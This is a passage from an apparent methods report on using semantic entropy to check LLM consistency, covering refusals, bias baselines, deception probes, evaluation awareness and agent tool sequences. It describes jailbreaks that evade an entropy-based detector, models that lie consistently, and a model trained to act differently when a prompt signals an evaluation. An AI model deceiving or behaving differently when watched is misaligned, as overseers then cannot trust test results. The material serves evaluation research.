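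A proper check would combine the two designs. The tester would sample each original request at least ten times, compute the entropy of the decisions, and test whether high-entropy requests are the ones where paraphrasing changes a refusal produced by greedy decoding. Ten samples seem a reasonable minimum. For Llama, the majority decision among ten responses matched the majority decision among all 20 for 97.8% of requests, compared with 92.5% for a single response. Both figures somewhat overstate reliability because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses.

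A request with low semantic entropy is not necessarily safe. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports on four attempts at autonomous AI research. One tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, by their high semantic entropy. The premise was that jailbreaks produce inconsistent responses because they set safety training against the instruction to help. The project later turned to the "consistency confound", in which a model responds to a jailbreak in nearly the same way every time, so entropy is low and the detector misses it. The detector can also wrongly flag complex but harmless prompts.

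### Choosing a baseline

A tester needs a suitable comparison to judge whether a change in behaviour is real. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender unchanged, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which chance could easily explain, so the result is little evidence of gender bias.

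Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how Llama 3.1 8B and 70B advise patients. The study used 100 clinical descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and four changes to the text: swapping gender, removing gender, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. They compared each change with paraphrases that altered a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five were for colourful language with the smaller model.

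A second baseline measured sampling noise with ten repeated samples of the unchanged prompt. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had effects larger than this noise, but only two of those significantly exceeded the effect of paraphrasing. Semantic entropy captures the variation in the resampling baseline, so a tester who used it as the only control could have attributed all 14 effects to gender or style.

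The right baseline depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether rewording affects answers at all, the tester should compare answers to reworded prompts with those from repeated runs of the same prompt. A claim that the model responds to gender in particular needs paraphrases as the baseline, since changing the gender also changes the wording. The paraphrases must also change about as much of the text as the gender edit does, because the amount of rewording can affect the result. For one of the care questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 6% of patients when paraphrasing altered 5% of the tokens, and for 14% when it altered 60%.

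A failure to exceed the baseline doesn't prove there is no effect. With 100 descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, the study could have missed modest effects, and paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning make the baseline too high. Yang and colleagues address part of this concern with a positive control. When they swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, far more often than it did after paraphrasing.

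They also found that flip rates can miss shifts in a model's answer probabilities. With Qwen3 32B, changing the gender in a short biography to female had a clear effect, lowering the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. Yet the flip rate for gender swaps was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions detects such shifts. For two prompts, it equals the between-prompt disagreement in the entropy decomposition. A check on an open-weight model should therefore report it alongside the flip rate.

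### Deception and evaluation awareness

A model that tells the same lie in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero, so the check can't detect consistent deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four Gemma 3 models on three datasets and found that the correlation between entropy and the scores of probes trained to detect deception never exceeded 0.454 in magnitude, and its sign varied between datasets and models. This is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy, because Kumar measured the entropy of next-token predictions inside the network, not of the meanings of answers, and used system prompts to instruct the models to deceive.

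A more general limit applies if a model can tell when someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows formally that test results can't distinguish two hypotheses about a model if both predict the same distribution of responses under the test, even if they predict very different behaviour elsewhere. Both hypotheses would also predict the same semantic entropy under the test, so measuring it doesn't help distinguish them.

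Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. If a behavioural test included both kinds of prompt, such a model could show low entropy and unstable behaviour. A tester who took low entropy as proof that the instability was a false alarm would dismiss real evidence that the model's behaviour depended on the signal. If every prompt contained the signal, neither the entropy nor the stability of the behaviour would look unusual.

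In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found that internal and behavioural measures of evaluation awareness can differ widely. The study used 400 prompts, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use, and 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Manek tested how well a probe on each model's activations separated the two groups, and asked the models directly which group each prompt belonged to. The table shows five of the models. Chance is 0.5 in both columns, but AUROC and accuracy are otherwise not on the same scale.

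| Model | Probe at its best layer (AUROC) | Model's own answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |

For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the activations distinguish the prompts fairly well, but the answers are no better than guesses. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Manek picked the best layer using the same prompts that produced the score, a mild form of circular analysis. Also, only 60% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers were usable, and another wording of the question might have produced better answers from any of the models.

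Semantic entropy would help distinguish two possible reasons for accuracy near 50% in these results. The model may answer "evaluation" every time, which gives an entropy of zero, or it may answer at random, which gives an entropy near 0.69 nats. Semantic entropy would not reveal the information that the probe found in the activations, because that information barely affects the answers.

### From open-weight to closed models

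With a closed model, a tester can usually still compute discrete semantic entropy but has less control over the test. OpenAI's o1 has no temperature setting, which is one reason Yagubyan left o1's partial results out of the averages. Yang and colleagues' more sensitive measures need next-token probabilities, which Anthropic's Claude models don't provide. A closed service may also run a separate safety filter, so a refusal can come from the filter rather than the model.

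An open-weight model can help testers find faults in the test itself, such as paraphrases that change the question or a judge that labels identical texts differently. They can then use the same paraphrases and judge on the closed model. The correlation between entropy and instability is less likely to carry over to the closed model. In the studies of refusals and evaluation awareness, results differed between models of similar size, and in the clinical study, the only significant effects disappeared in the larger version of the same model. A tester should therefore measure the correlation again on the closed model and set new thresholds.

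A sensible first step is to run the text-only version of the check on the open-weight model too. If it leads to the same conclusions there as the version that uses token probabilities, losing access to those probabilities probably matters less.

### Tests of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. Its final message is a poor measure of its consistency. Yagubyan ran six models on such tasks at a temperature of 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. Clustering the messages by meaning would remove differences in phrasing, but it can miss differences in what the agents did, as when two agents report "I've told Alice" after sending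 her different emails.

Yagubyan instead compared the actions. To measure how similar two runs' tool sequences were, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another also searches the inbox in between, the similarity is 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87 for the tool sequences and 0.69 for the details passed to the tools, such as names, dates and search terms, which Yagubyan compared using a separate measure of overlap.

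Tasks with more similar tool sequences also had higher success rates, at 90% in the more consistent half and 61% in the less consistent half. Agreement on the details didn't predict success. This suggests that a semantic cluster for agents should ignore a difference between "Alice" and "alice" but not a missing step. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the criteria for success included using the required tools. A run that leaves out a required tool both fails the task and makes the sequences less similar.

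Another problem with applying semantic entropy to whole sequences is that uncertainty accumulates with each step. Suppose an agent takes its usual action with 90% probability at every step and has one alternative. The entropy is 0.33 nats per step, or 3.25 nats over ten steps if the choices are independent. The most that can be measured from ten runs is 2.30 nats. Longer tasks would also look more uncertain even if the agent were equally sure at every step.

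Measuring one step at a time avoids this. The tester can save the history up to a given point, sample the next action ten times and cluster the actions by their effect. Early steps are worth measuring first, since 60% of the differences between Yagubyan's runs began in the first two, and so are steps that are hard to undo, such as sending an email. To check sensitivity to wording, the tester can reword the original instruction, keep the rest of the history the same and compare the next actions. Yagubyan gave every run of a task the same instruction, so the study doesn't show whether rewording changes what the agent does at the same steps where repeated runs diverge.
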